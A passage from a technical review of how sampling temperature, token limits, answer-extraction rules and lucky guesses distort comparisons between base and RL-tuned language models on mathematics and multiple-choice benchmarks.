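| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18 percent of the RL gain, and on AIME it did no better than greedy decoding. Part of the contrast with Karan and Du comes from the baseline, because sampling at T = 0.6 already includes some sharpening. The baseline cannot explain all of it, because even measured from their low-temperature scores, Karan and Du's method closed 61 and 70 percent of the remaining gap for the two Qwen models. Differences between the RL runs probably contribute too. Responses from Karan and Du's RL-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, while those from the RL-tuned model in the AIME tests were about twice as long as its base model's.

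### When RL changes which token comes first

Dividing all the scores by T never changes their order. If token a is more likely than token b in the base model and RL reverses that order, no temperature will reverse it in the base model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of RL's gain comes from such reversals by generating responses with both models. At each step, they compared the models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, they used the RL-tuned model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model at T = 0.6.

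The two models disagreed at about 4 percent of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per response. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 was 10.0 percent for the base model and 19.3 percent for the RL-tuned model. The combination scored 18.4 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the gain (95 percent interval, 77 to 109).

A control experiment separates the effect of the reversals from that of sharpening. Every combined response began with "Alright", and this opening alone raised the base model's score to 13.2 percent. When the program also chose the base model's most likely token wherever the models disagreed, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero at those points, the score rose by another 1.5 points. Choosing the RL-tuned model's token instead added 5.2 points.

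One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions fall into two families, of 51 and 67 pairs. In one combined response, the base model had just added these to get 118. Its most likely next token was the start of a new heading, while the RL-tuned model's was "Wait". After that word, the base model wrote most of a check for overlap, found that (0, 0) belonged to both families, and gave the right answer, 117. On its own, the base model got this problem wrong in all 16 samples.

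The timing of the word matters too: when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" after formulas, pass@1 fell to 4.5 percent. The experiment shows that RL changed more than the sharpness of the distribution, at least for this model, but it doesn't rule out that the base model could have found these solutions. Because the base model continues from text that includes the borrowed tokens, those 4 percent of the tokens can change what it writes in the other 96 percent.

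### Changing the temperature of an RL-tuned model

Yue and colleagues tested both models at several temperatures. Above T = 1.0, the base model performed worse and wrote less coherent text, while the RL-tuned model stayed fairly stable. They chose T = 0.6 because both models performed well there. A comparison at T = 1.2 would have made RL look better only because the base model performs worse at that temperature.

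If the doubling example is partly right, it would help explain the stability, since an RL-tuned model at T = 1.2 would then sample like its base model at 0.6. Training may also contribute, because Yue and colleagues, in their own runs, and Cheng and colleagues both sampled the training responses at T = 1.0, so RL directly rewarded those models for correct answers at that temperature.

Yue and colleagues raised the RL-tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at T = 0.6, but this recovered only a little of the RL-tuned model's lost coverage. On AMC 2023, matching the entropy required a temperature of 0.9, which raised the RL-tuned model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The rest of the loss must come from something that a single temperature cannot undo, such as reversals in which tokens are more probable.

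Cheng and colleagues improved pass@k at large k by raising the temperature or top-p, and they attribute the narrowing to the fall in entropy during RL. Their standard top-p of 0.7 excludes many tokens, so raising either setting could restore more variety than it could under the settings of Yue and colleagues.

A higher temperature eventually stops helping. Zhang and colleagues ran the RL-tuned Qwen3-4B at three temperatures on the 120 AIME problems, with top-p fixed at 0.95. These are the pass@256 scores, in percent:

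| Method | Temperature | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| RL-tuned model | 0.4 | 58.25 |
| RL-tuned model | 0.6 | 61.40 |
| RL-tuned model | 0.8 | 59.10 |
| Base model | 0.6 | 61.64 |
| Base model with RL-tuned choices at disagreements | 0.6 | 67.50 |

The three RL-tuned results differ by at most four problems, so they do not show precisely which temperature is best. They suggest that no setting in this range would have given the RL-tuned model a clear lead over the base model. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the base model's temperature, so its best score might be higher than 61.64.

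The combined method leads the RL-tuned model by 6.1 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is nearly as large, but that interval just includes zero. A plain mixture, with 92 percent of responses from the RL-tuned model and the rest from the base model, scored only 61.45. RL's token choices can therefore be compatible with wide coverage, even when the RL-tuned model alone has lost some coverage. The combined method runs both models at every step, so it is useful for diagnosis but takes too much compute to be an efficient way to get better answers.

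### The best temperature depends on the number of tries

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. At T = 0.3, a model solves the easy problem in 90 percent of tries and the hard one in 0.1 percent. At T = 1.0, the rates are 70 percent and 2 percent. Pass@1 is higher at the lower temperature, at 45 percent compared with 36. With 64 tries, the model is nearly certain to solve the easy problem at either temperature, so the difference in pass@64 comes almost entirely from the hard one. Pass@64 is therefore higher at T = 1.0, at 86 percent compared with 53.

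In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this effect in four models on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM (a set of questions about what people believe others believe). For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak as the temperature varied. At T = 0 (greedy decoding), the success rate is either 1 or 0. Rates that started at 1 fell as the temperature rose, while those that started at 0 rose to a maximum at some positive temperature and then fell towards zero as the text became random.

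Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of tries needed for a 63 percent chance of success:

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

When p, the success rate on a single try, is small, a question's hardness is close to 1/p. They prove that, for a given k, an extra try helps most on questions whose hardness equals k, because much easier questions are already solved and much harder ones will probably still fail. For k = 64, an extra try helps most on questions with success rates between roughly 0.25 and 5 percent. The best temperature for pass@64 is the one that suits those questions, and it may be a poor choice for pass@1.

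Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) argue in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* that samples should be spread over many temperatures. With 1,024 samples at T = 0.6, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0 percent of AIME 2025. Pooling the samples from all temperatures between 0 and 1.2 raised this to 73.3 percent. The pool was about 12 times as large, but the extra samples alone do not seem to explain the gain, because 13,312 samples at T = 0.7 solved no further problems once the researchers excluded lucky guesses.

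Some of the apparent specialisation is probably due to chance. In the main example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 tries at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail all 1,024 tries about 14 percent of the time. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture of temperatures was only modestly better than a single temperature chosen for the right k.

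Mixing temperatures can also bias a comparison with an RL-tuned model. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained model, with Polaris-4B-Preview, an RL-tuned version of it. At a single temperature, Polaris kept a higher pass@k as k grew. When they spread Qwen3-4B's samples over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it matched Polaris, with each model failing on three of the 30 problems. But they sampled Polaris only at 1.4. If they drew 128 samples per question at each temperature, Qwen3-4B also had more than ten times as many tries. A fair test would have given Polaris the same range of temperatures and the same total number of samples.

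### Greedy and sampled pass@1

Papers use "pass@1" for both greedy accuracy and average sampled accuracy, but only the second estimates the success rate p. Greedy decoding also may not produce the most likely response. In the example with one response beginning with a and three beginning with b, it would choose b because those three are more likely in total, even though the most likely single response begins with a.

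On a small test, this can greatly change the apparent gain from RL. In the AIME 2024 results above, the RL-tuned Qwen3-4B has a sampled score of 23.1 percent. That is 13.1 points above the base model's sampled score but only 6.5 points above the base model's greedy score, which comes from five correct responses out of 30.

A base model can score higher with sampling than with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 76.0 percent with sampling and 74.6 percent with greedy decoding. An evaluator should therefore use the same decoding method for the base and RL-tuned models, preferably sampling.

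### What the token limit cuts off

Because unfinished responses normally count as wrong, the measured success rate with a limit of L tokens is

p_L = P(the response is correct and ends within L tokens)

Raising the token limit L can increase the success rate on a problem but never lower it. If every correct solution needs at least 9,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 makes the success rate 0, regardless of the number of tries.

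RL often makes responses longer. During Zhang and colleagues' training run, the median response grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. On AIME, where the limit was 8,192 tokens, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL-tuned model's averaged 6,504. The limit probably cut off many of the RL-tuned model's responses, since their average length was so close to it. A limit of 3,000 tokens, like the one used for Oat-Zero-7B's published AIME score, would have cut off most of that model's responses and could have hidden the benefit of RL altogether.

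Base model responses may instead reach the token limit because they are repeating themselves. In the power-sampling comparison, 12.2 percent of the base model's AIME responses under ordinary sampling had no final answer, and 6.7 percent ended in repetition. Power sampling nearly doubled both shares, to 22.4 and 13.1 percent. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text can get stuck in it. A higher limit helps a response that is still making progress, but one that repeats the same sentence will usually go on repeating it.

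RL can reduce these failures because an unfinished response earns no reward for correctness. In the same training run, the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 40.8 to 2.7 percent. Some of the gain from RL may therefore come from finishing within the token limit. To see how much, an evaluator can report the share of each model's responses that reached the limit, count the repetitive ones separately, and rerun the test with a higher limit.

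Longer responses also mean that the same number of tries uses more tokens. On the 120 AIME problems, the RL-tuned model used about twice as many tokens per try as the base model. With 256 tries each, the base model scores 61.6 percent and the RL-tuned model 61.4 percent. If the RL-tuned model gets only 128 tries, so that both models use about the same number of tokens, its score drops to 57.1 percent. At half that number of tokens, with 128 tries for the base model and 64 for the RL-tuned model, the base model is already slightly ahead.

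### Four ways to match the temperatures

An evaluator can give both models the same temperature, match their entropy, use each model's best temperature, or find the best temperature for each model at each k. The doubling example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose there is no top-p cut-off and a base model has these scores:

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 70% |
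| 0.6 | 45% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 75% |

If RL has merely doubled every score, the RL-tuned model gets the same results at twice the temperature. These are its leads over the base model, in points, if an evaluator chooses from the temperatures that correspond to this table:

| Matching rule | Base T | RL-tuned T | Lead on pass@1 | Lead on pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same T | 0.6 | 0.6 | +5 | −10 |
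| Same T | 1.2 | 1.2 | +15 | +5 |
| Matched entropy | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best T for pass@1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best T for each k | 0.3, then 0.6 | 0.6, then 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.6 the lead changes between the two values of k, and at T = 1.2 the RL-tuned model leads at both. Temperature alone produces both results. A real RL-tuned model also changes how tokens rank by probability, so the other three rules usually won't agree this closely.

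Comparing the base and RL-tuned models at the same temperature shows the effect of switching from one to the other without changing the settings. This comparison is useful and anyone can repeat it, but it can't separate what RL taught the model from the effect of sharper sampling, and the result may hold only at that temperature.

Matching entropy tests whether an RL-tuned model loses coverage just because its samples vary less. But entropy is averaged over thousands of tokens, so two models can have the same average even if one varies only in wording, such as "so" or "thus", and the other varies in its choice of method. Only the second model explores different solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al.) therefore measures the entropy of final answers as well as that of tokens.

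Comparisons that match entropy also depend on how it is measured. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe always calculate token entropy from the probabilities at T = 1, even for text sampled at another temperature, while *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) uses temperature-adjusted entropy. Evaluators who match entropy should report which measure they used.

Giving each model its own best temperature compares the models as a careful user would run them, so it is the natural rule for pass@1. The comparison becomes misleading if the evaluator uses the temperature chosen for pass@1 to draw the whole pass@k curve, because the best temperature for one sample may be too low to give enough variety across 256. If this reduces one model's coverage more than the other's, it can create a crossover between the curves or change the k at which they cross.

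Choosing the best temperature separately for each k is the strongest test of a claimed crossover, because neither model can lose at large k merely because its temperature was set too low. None of the studies above did this for both a base model and its RL-tuned version. The resulting curve joins the best points from several temperatures, so no single temperature produces all of it. This method also takes many more samples and gives the evaluator more chances to pick a lucky result.

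Tuning any sampling setting on the test problems can inflate the reported score. Suppose ten temperatures are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. An evaluator who tunes only the RL-tuned model this way would report a gain of about 3 points even if RL had not improved the model.

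As with prompts, the evaluator should therefore tune the sampling settings for both models with equal effort on problems outside the test set, then run the test once with the chosen settings. The range of temperatures tried should be wide enough that neither model's best temperature is at either end. For example, the evaluator could tune on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 and test on those from 2024 and 2025.

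The tuning problems do not have to match the test closely in difficulty. Orly and colleagues chose temperatures after randomly reweighting easy and hard questions, then scored them on the original mix. When the two mixes differed moderately (a KL divergence of 1 to 2), 99 percent of the chosen temperatures reduced performance by less than a tenth. They varied difficulty only within one test at a time, so it is still safer to tune on mathematics for a mathematics test and on code for a code test.

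## Reading the final answer from the output

Most sampled responses contain hundreds of tokens of working, with the answer near the end. If RL changes where a model writes its answer, the answer extractor may find it more often, which can raise the score even if the answers are no better.

### How extractors find an answer

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, copied nine extractors from six public code repositories. These are the main types:

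| Extractor | Where it reads the answer |
|---|---|
| MATH benchmark code | The last `\boxed{}` |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last `\boxed{}`, or the whole response if there is none |
| OpenAI's simple-evals, multiple choice | The first "Answer: X" |
| Qwen2.5-Math | On most tests, the last `\boxed{}`, then phrases such as "the answer is", then the last number; on multiple choice it can also take a letter from the text |
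| Strict GSM8K rule | The first number after four hash signs (`####`) |
| Flexible GSM8K rule | The last number anywhere |

Each extraction rule fails in different cases. Open-Reasoner-Zero's code normally receives only text that contains a box. When Lyu applied it to full responses and graded the first character, responses that began with the word "Answer" counted as option A. This gave credit to 7.0 percent of the base models' multiple-choice responses and 4.6 percent of the RL-tuned models'.

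For mathematics, the grader must also check whether the extracted answer equals the key. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source grader, parses LaTeX into algebraic expressions and tests whether they are equal, but it must first find the right expression. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found that Math-Verify had extracted 3 from some responses that ended with −3.5. The last-number rule failed on other responses because the model repeated a quantity from the question after giving the correct answer.

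A score therefore has two factors:

score = q × u

The score is the extraction rate q, the share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer, multiplied by u, the share of those answers that are correct. If u stays at 0.8 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 40 to 72 percent.

### Scoring the same responses twice

Lyu's leading example is a question about a runner's average speed from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RL-tuned version from SimpleRL-Zoo ended with a boxed B. Both answers were right, but an extractor that recognizes only boxed answers credits only the second.

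To measure how often this happens, Lyu scored each pair of models with a public extractor h and again with a fixed extractor ω, which applies one set of rules to both models:

reported gain = accuracy(RL, h) − accuracy(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = accuracy(RL, ω) − accuracy(base, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

The fixed extractor accepts a boxed letter, a letter that stands alone on a line, or a letter that follows a cue such as "the answer is" or "option". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong.

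On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the same responses showed a gain of 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain is the difference, 20.8 points, or 68 percent of the reported gain.

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the RL-tuned model's, often because the base model had written out an option on its own line. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found many of these answers, and the gain with that extractor was only 1.0 point.

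The main result covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests outside the mathematics that the RL reward had checked. Lyu tested seven pairs, built on five base models, in which RL started from the base model with no supervised training in between. The pool includes only the 46 comparisons, from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read both models' answers. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The pooled format share was 82 percent (95 percent interval, 77 to 87).

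RL had mostly changed where the models put their answers. Among responses with an answer that the fixed extractor could read, 27 percent of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58 percent of those from the RL-tuned models. Nearly all of the base models' other answers were in ordinary sentences.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result needed a check that didn't depend on it. Two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model wrote each one, and a third settled their disagreements. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the readers found the same one 98.6 percent of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer where the extractor found none, and those answers were more often correct for the RL-tuned models than for the base models. With their readings, the format share is 77 percent (interval,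 70 to 85), though no person has read the responses.

### Where the 82 percent figure applies

Extractors that look for a boxed answer first produced 98 percent of the reported gain in the pool. The format share was 85 and 83 percent for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56 percent for Qwen2.5-Math's, which also accepts letters in the text. Lyu chose to use the box-first extractors on these tests, whose own repositories mostly don't.

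For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version, the choice of extractor determines whether RL appears to help. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer, RL showed a gain of 31.8 points with the box-only extractor, a gain of 3.8 with the fixed one and a loss of 12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's. The SimpleRL-Zoo developers published a gain of 18.6 points for the same pair, using their own prompt and a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's. Lyu did not reproduce their evaluation, so the 82 percent is not an estimate for this or any other published result, but the same problem could affect many published results. Lyu found 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results in 18 recent model releases, and at least 13 of them came from answers extracted from generated text.

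The format share also depends on the prompt. It was 79 percent when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86 percent when it didn't. In a pilot with another prompt, it was only 31 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, because the base model stated no readable answer in 45 percent of its responses. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as the RL-tuned model (55.8 percent against 56.7). RL had mainly taught the model to give an answer at all, which the format share does not count as format.

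Only one larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-32B, had enough gains to analyse, and its format share was 2.1 percent (interval, −18.5 to 19.9). With the prompt that asked for a box, the base model already boxed 99 percent of its answers, so RL had little formatting to change.

With the plain prompt, the agreement is partly a coincidence. The MATH extractor found an answer in at most 3 percent of the base model's responses and 19 percent of DAPO's, and the gains calculated from those answers were 9.8 to 12.2 points. The fixed extractor read most of both models' responses, and the gains were 10.4 to 12.8 points. Lyu points out that the two results are based on different answers. Seven of the nine comparisons used the plain prompt, so the 2.1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks for the larger models avoiding the problem.

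### Why format matters on some mathematics tests and not others

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found almost no format gain with the box-only extractors. The average gain was 9.7 points with them and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. Both models in each pair already boxed nearly all their answers, with a box in 96 to 97 percent of the responses that had a readable answer.

Two other 2026 studies found large format effects on the same tests. Chang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for 100 steps of GRPO. They prompted the models to give the final answer after `####`. Their strict extractor takes the first number after that marker. Their lenient one does the same but uses the last number in the response if the marker is missing.

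Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 11.1 percent on GSM8K with the strict extractor and 70.7 percent with the lenient one. After training, it scored 75.4 percent with both. The strict score rose by 64.3 points and the lenient score by 4.6, so about 93 percent of the strict gain came from closing the gap between the two extractors.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its strict score required a correct answer inside a box or a pair of answer tags. In one example, the starting model got the correct answer, 7, but didn't put it in a box or tags. The RL-tuned model did essentially the same arithmetic and formatted the answer as required. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

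The required format explains most of the contrast with Lyu. All the gains here are in points:

| Starting model and test | Required format | Strict gain | Lenient or fixed-extractor gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | Number after `####` | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | Number after `####` | 19.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | Number after `####` | 13.9 | −0.2 |
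| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Box or answer tags | 13 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 base models (7B), MATH-500 and GSM8K | Box | 9.7 | 9.6 |

RL can produce a large format gain only if the starting model often fails to use the required format. Chang and colleagues tested this by changing the answer marker in both the prompt and the reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 69.1 points when they required `####` but only 6.9 when they required a boxed answer. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct used neither format reliably at first and gained about 30 points with each. When they kept `####` in the prompt but rewarded any correct answer, Qwen's gain under strict scoring fell from an average of 62.7 points to 7.3.

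The same sensitivity appears on MATH-500 before any RL. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.0 percent with the strict extractor and 75.4 percent with Math-Verify. When the prompt asked for the `####` format, it scored 53.0 and 73.4 percent.

Better formatting can explain only a small part of the gain from RL. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on mathematics raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.6 to 79.8 percent on MATH-500. Responses with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8 to 0.6 percent of the total. Other errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 percent, which accounts for 7.0 of the 8.2 points gained. The paper calls these reasoning errors, but the two categories cover every wrong response, so the second presumably also includes responses that never reached an answer.

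Longer training can also add correct answers after the model has learned the format. In one run in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, strict accuracy reached 40.8 percent after 2,000 further steps, up from the starting model's 5.0 percent. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so about 11 of the 36 points gained in strict accuracy came from more correct answers.

### When the lenient score is wrong too

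A lenient extractor can still pick the wrong answer. Chang and colleagues had two people identify the final answer in each of 625 responses sampled from three settings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, the gain was 2 to 5 points by the human labels, close to the lenient figure. The sample was small, and the 95 percent interval for the human-labeled gain runs from −27 to +30 points, but this still shows that the strict score overstated the gain by at least 34 points.

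RL can also make a model worse at following the requested answer format. Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after `####` in 95 percent of GSM8K responses when asked to. After RL that rewarded boxed answers, this share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five training runs, because the model kept using boxes. On MATH-500, one of these models lost 10.4 points with the strict `####` extractor, which would make RL look harmful, but gained 0.8 points with Math-Verify.

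On 67 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, the version trained to use `####` put the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the marker. In one response it derived −50 and then wrote `#### 50`, and in another it changed 6 + 9i to 69. GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, so RL may have taught the model to write only digits after the marker. An extractor that accepts the boxed answer marks these responses correct, but a user who reads the last line gets the wrong answer.

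### Rewarding the box alone

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much RL could raise a score without rewarding correctness. According to Lyu, a reward for merely producing a boxed expression raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points. This is about half the 29.1-point gain that *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, gives for the ordinary correctness reward. Lyu adds that a format reward also recovered most of the gain in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiments with one training problem.

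Rewarding the use of boxes can make correct answers easier to extract, but it can also move the model towards a style of response in which it solves more problems, as an opening cue does. A single score cannot separate the two effects, so it would be wrong to attribute all 13.8 points to formatting. Before any training, changing the prompt alone could move this model's score by more than 13.8 points.

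Random rewards make a pure format explanation less likely. They raised the same model's score by 21.4 points, even though they did not favour boxes. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- A feature of the training algorithm called clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model, may strengthen the model's existing habit of reasoning in code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.
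- The effect may depend on the strength of the model. One study found that the clipping bias was too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours a version of the second explanation, in which training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. These results fit memorisation, but they would also fit a habit that helps only Qwen models on easier problems, so the question is still open. The 13.8 points are a reason to include a format-only training run as a control when judging an RL result, preferably evaluated on a test newer than the model.

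### Why the cost is large with one try and small with 256

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability c and writes the answer in the required format with probability q, independently. Its measured success rate is c × q, and its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − cq)^k

When cq is small, this is close to the chance with perfect formatting and only kq tries. If the extractor can read 16 percent of the answers, 256 tries are worth about 41. Here is the effect on three problems:

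| Probability of a correct answer | 1 try, all readable | 1 try, 16% readable | 256 tries, all readable | 256 tries, 16% readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 11.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 1.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.2% | 92.4% | 33.6% |

With one try, poor formatting removes 84 percent of the score on every problem. With 256 tries, it hardly lowers the score on problems that the model solves fairly often, because one readable correct answer is enough. It still lowers the score a lot on problems that the model rarely solves.

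GSM8K consists mostly of problems that these models solve often. Chang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of its 1,319 test problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after RL with the `####` reward. These are the scores in percent, with the single-try figures from their main evaluation:

| Extractor | Before RL, 1 try | After RL, 1 try | Before RL, 256 tries | After RL, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
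| Strict `####` | 11.1 | 75.4 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
| Math-Verify | 71.4 | 75.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

The strict extractor lowered the starting model's score by 60 points with one try and by 4 points with 256. It also changed which model led at 256 tries. With the strict extractor, the RL-tuned model solved 49 problems that the starting model missed, and missed 5 that the starting model solved. With Math-Verify, those counts were 3 and 10, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). Only the strict extractor's results look like strong evidence that the RL-tuned model has wider coverage.

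An extractor that misses the base model's answers can therefore move a crossover to a larger k or hide it. It cannot explain why the base models overtook their RL-tuned versions in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, because answers missed due to poor formatting would have lowered the base models' scores.

### MATH-500 with two graders

More tries do not help if the grader rejects a model's answer every time, for example because it cannot parse the notation. This may be why grader differences persist at 20 tries in Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*. They compared base and instruction-tuned models on MATH-500 with a standard grader based on text patterns and with Math-Verify. These are the instruction-tuned models' leads in pass@20, in points:

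| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Qwen3-14B's base model led the instruction-tuned model by 10.8 points with one grader (88.8 to 78.0 percent) but by only 0.8 with Math-Verify (85.2 to 84.4). Neither grader consistently gave higher scores, since Math-Verify raised the instruction-tuned model's score but lowered the base model's and both DeepSeek scores. The difference between the Kimi-K2 scores changed sign, but this means little because 0.4 points is two problems.

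Munjal and colleagues decoded the base and tuned models differently, so the leads don't cleanly measure the effect of instruction tuning. They used ordinary sampling for the tuned models, but started each base model response with a different likely first token and then continued greedily. This difference could affect which model leads, but it doesn't explain why the lead changes with the grader. The comparison also doesn't isolate RL, although the same error could affect an RL-tuned model's lead.

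### Re-scoring stored responses

If the evaluator has kept the full responses, anyone with the files can apply a second extractor to both models and see how much of the gain remains, without repeating the sampling or the RL. Rescoring takes little compute. In Lyu's main experiment, generating the responses took about 30 GPU-hours, and all the later scoring ran on a laptop.

The evaluator should also report each model's extraction rate, because a second extractor can introduce its own bias. In one check on MMLU, Lyu tried an extractor that guessed answers from loose patterns. It found an answer in 80 percent of the base model's responses and nearly 100 percent of the RL-tuned model's. The format share fell from 88 to 55 percent. The extraction rates differed by 19 points, just inside Lyu's 20-point limit for the main result, so a stricter limit would be safer.

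An extractor that does not guess can miss correct answers and make a model's score too low. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by 19 points on 100 questions after RL because the model put answers in places that the fixed extractor does not read. When the extractor did find an answer, the RL-tuned model was right 75.5 percent of the time and the base model 73.8 percent. The extraction rates show that most of the apparent loss came from unread answers.

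If two extractors disagree on some responses, those are the ones to read by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. The cause of the disagreement can be trivial. Chang and colleagues' strict extractor missed the answer in 150 (11 percent) of the 1,319 GSM8K responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before RL, because the model had written a currency sign between the marker and the number.

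## Checking whether correct answers were lucky guesses

A response can give the correct answer where the extractor looks for it and still contain no valid solution. One AIME 2024 problem asks for a bound on the squared diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a response in which the base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross. It still got the correct answer, 480, so pass@k counts the problem as solved. With hundreds of tries per problem, lucky answers like this might explain some of the base models' lead at large k.

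### What uniform guessing would score

Suppose a model ignores the problem and picks one of m possible answers at random. Each try is right with probability 1/m, so k independent tries include the right answer with probability

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

| Possible answers | 1 try | 16 tries | 128 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 41.9% | 98.7% | 100% |
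| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 64.1% |

With 1,024 tries per problem, this guesser would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME problems in a year.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on a probability task from OMEGA, a collection of program-generated mathematics problems. The test problems have only 30 different answers between them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for the paper's RL runs, reached a pass@k of 1 at 8,192 tries. Someone guessing uniformly among those 30 answers would need only about 200 tries for a 99.9 percent chance of getting any given problem right. A sound method that worked once in 1,000 tries would also score almost 1 at 8,192 tries, so the perfect score is not evidence of either guessing or an ability to do probability.

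### Why real guesses are not uniform

On some problems, models guess correctly much more often than the formula implies. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made an RL-tuned Qwen3-4B give a final answer with no working, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. On four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024, those answers included the right one for 33 to 73 percent of problems. Drawing 64 different numbers at random from AIME's range would include the right answer 6.4 percent of the time.

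The candidate answers suggest why a guess can be correct. Mang and colleagues list 13 candidates for a problem whose answer is 468, a multiple of 13. Twelve of the candidates are also multiples of 13, presumably because the model had picked up on a number in the problem. Mang and colleagues also suspect that the model remembered some answers from pretraining. When a flawed solution jumped to the right result without any derivation (a "miracle step"), the 64 answers included the right one 83 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other flawed solutions. This difference is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

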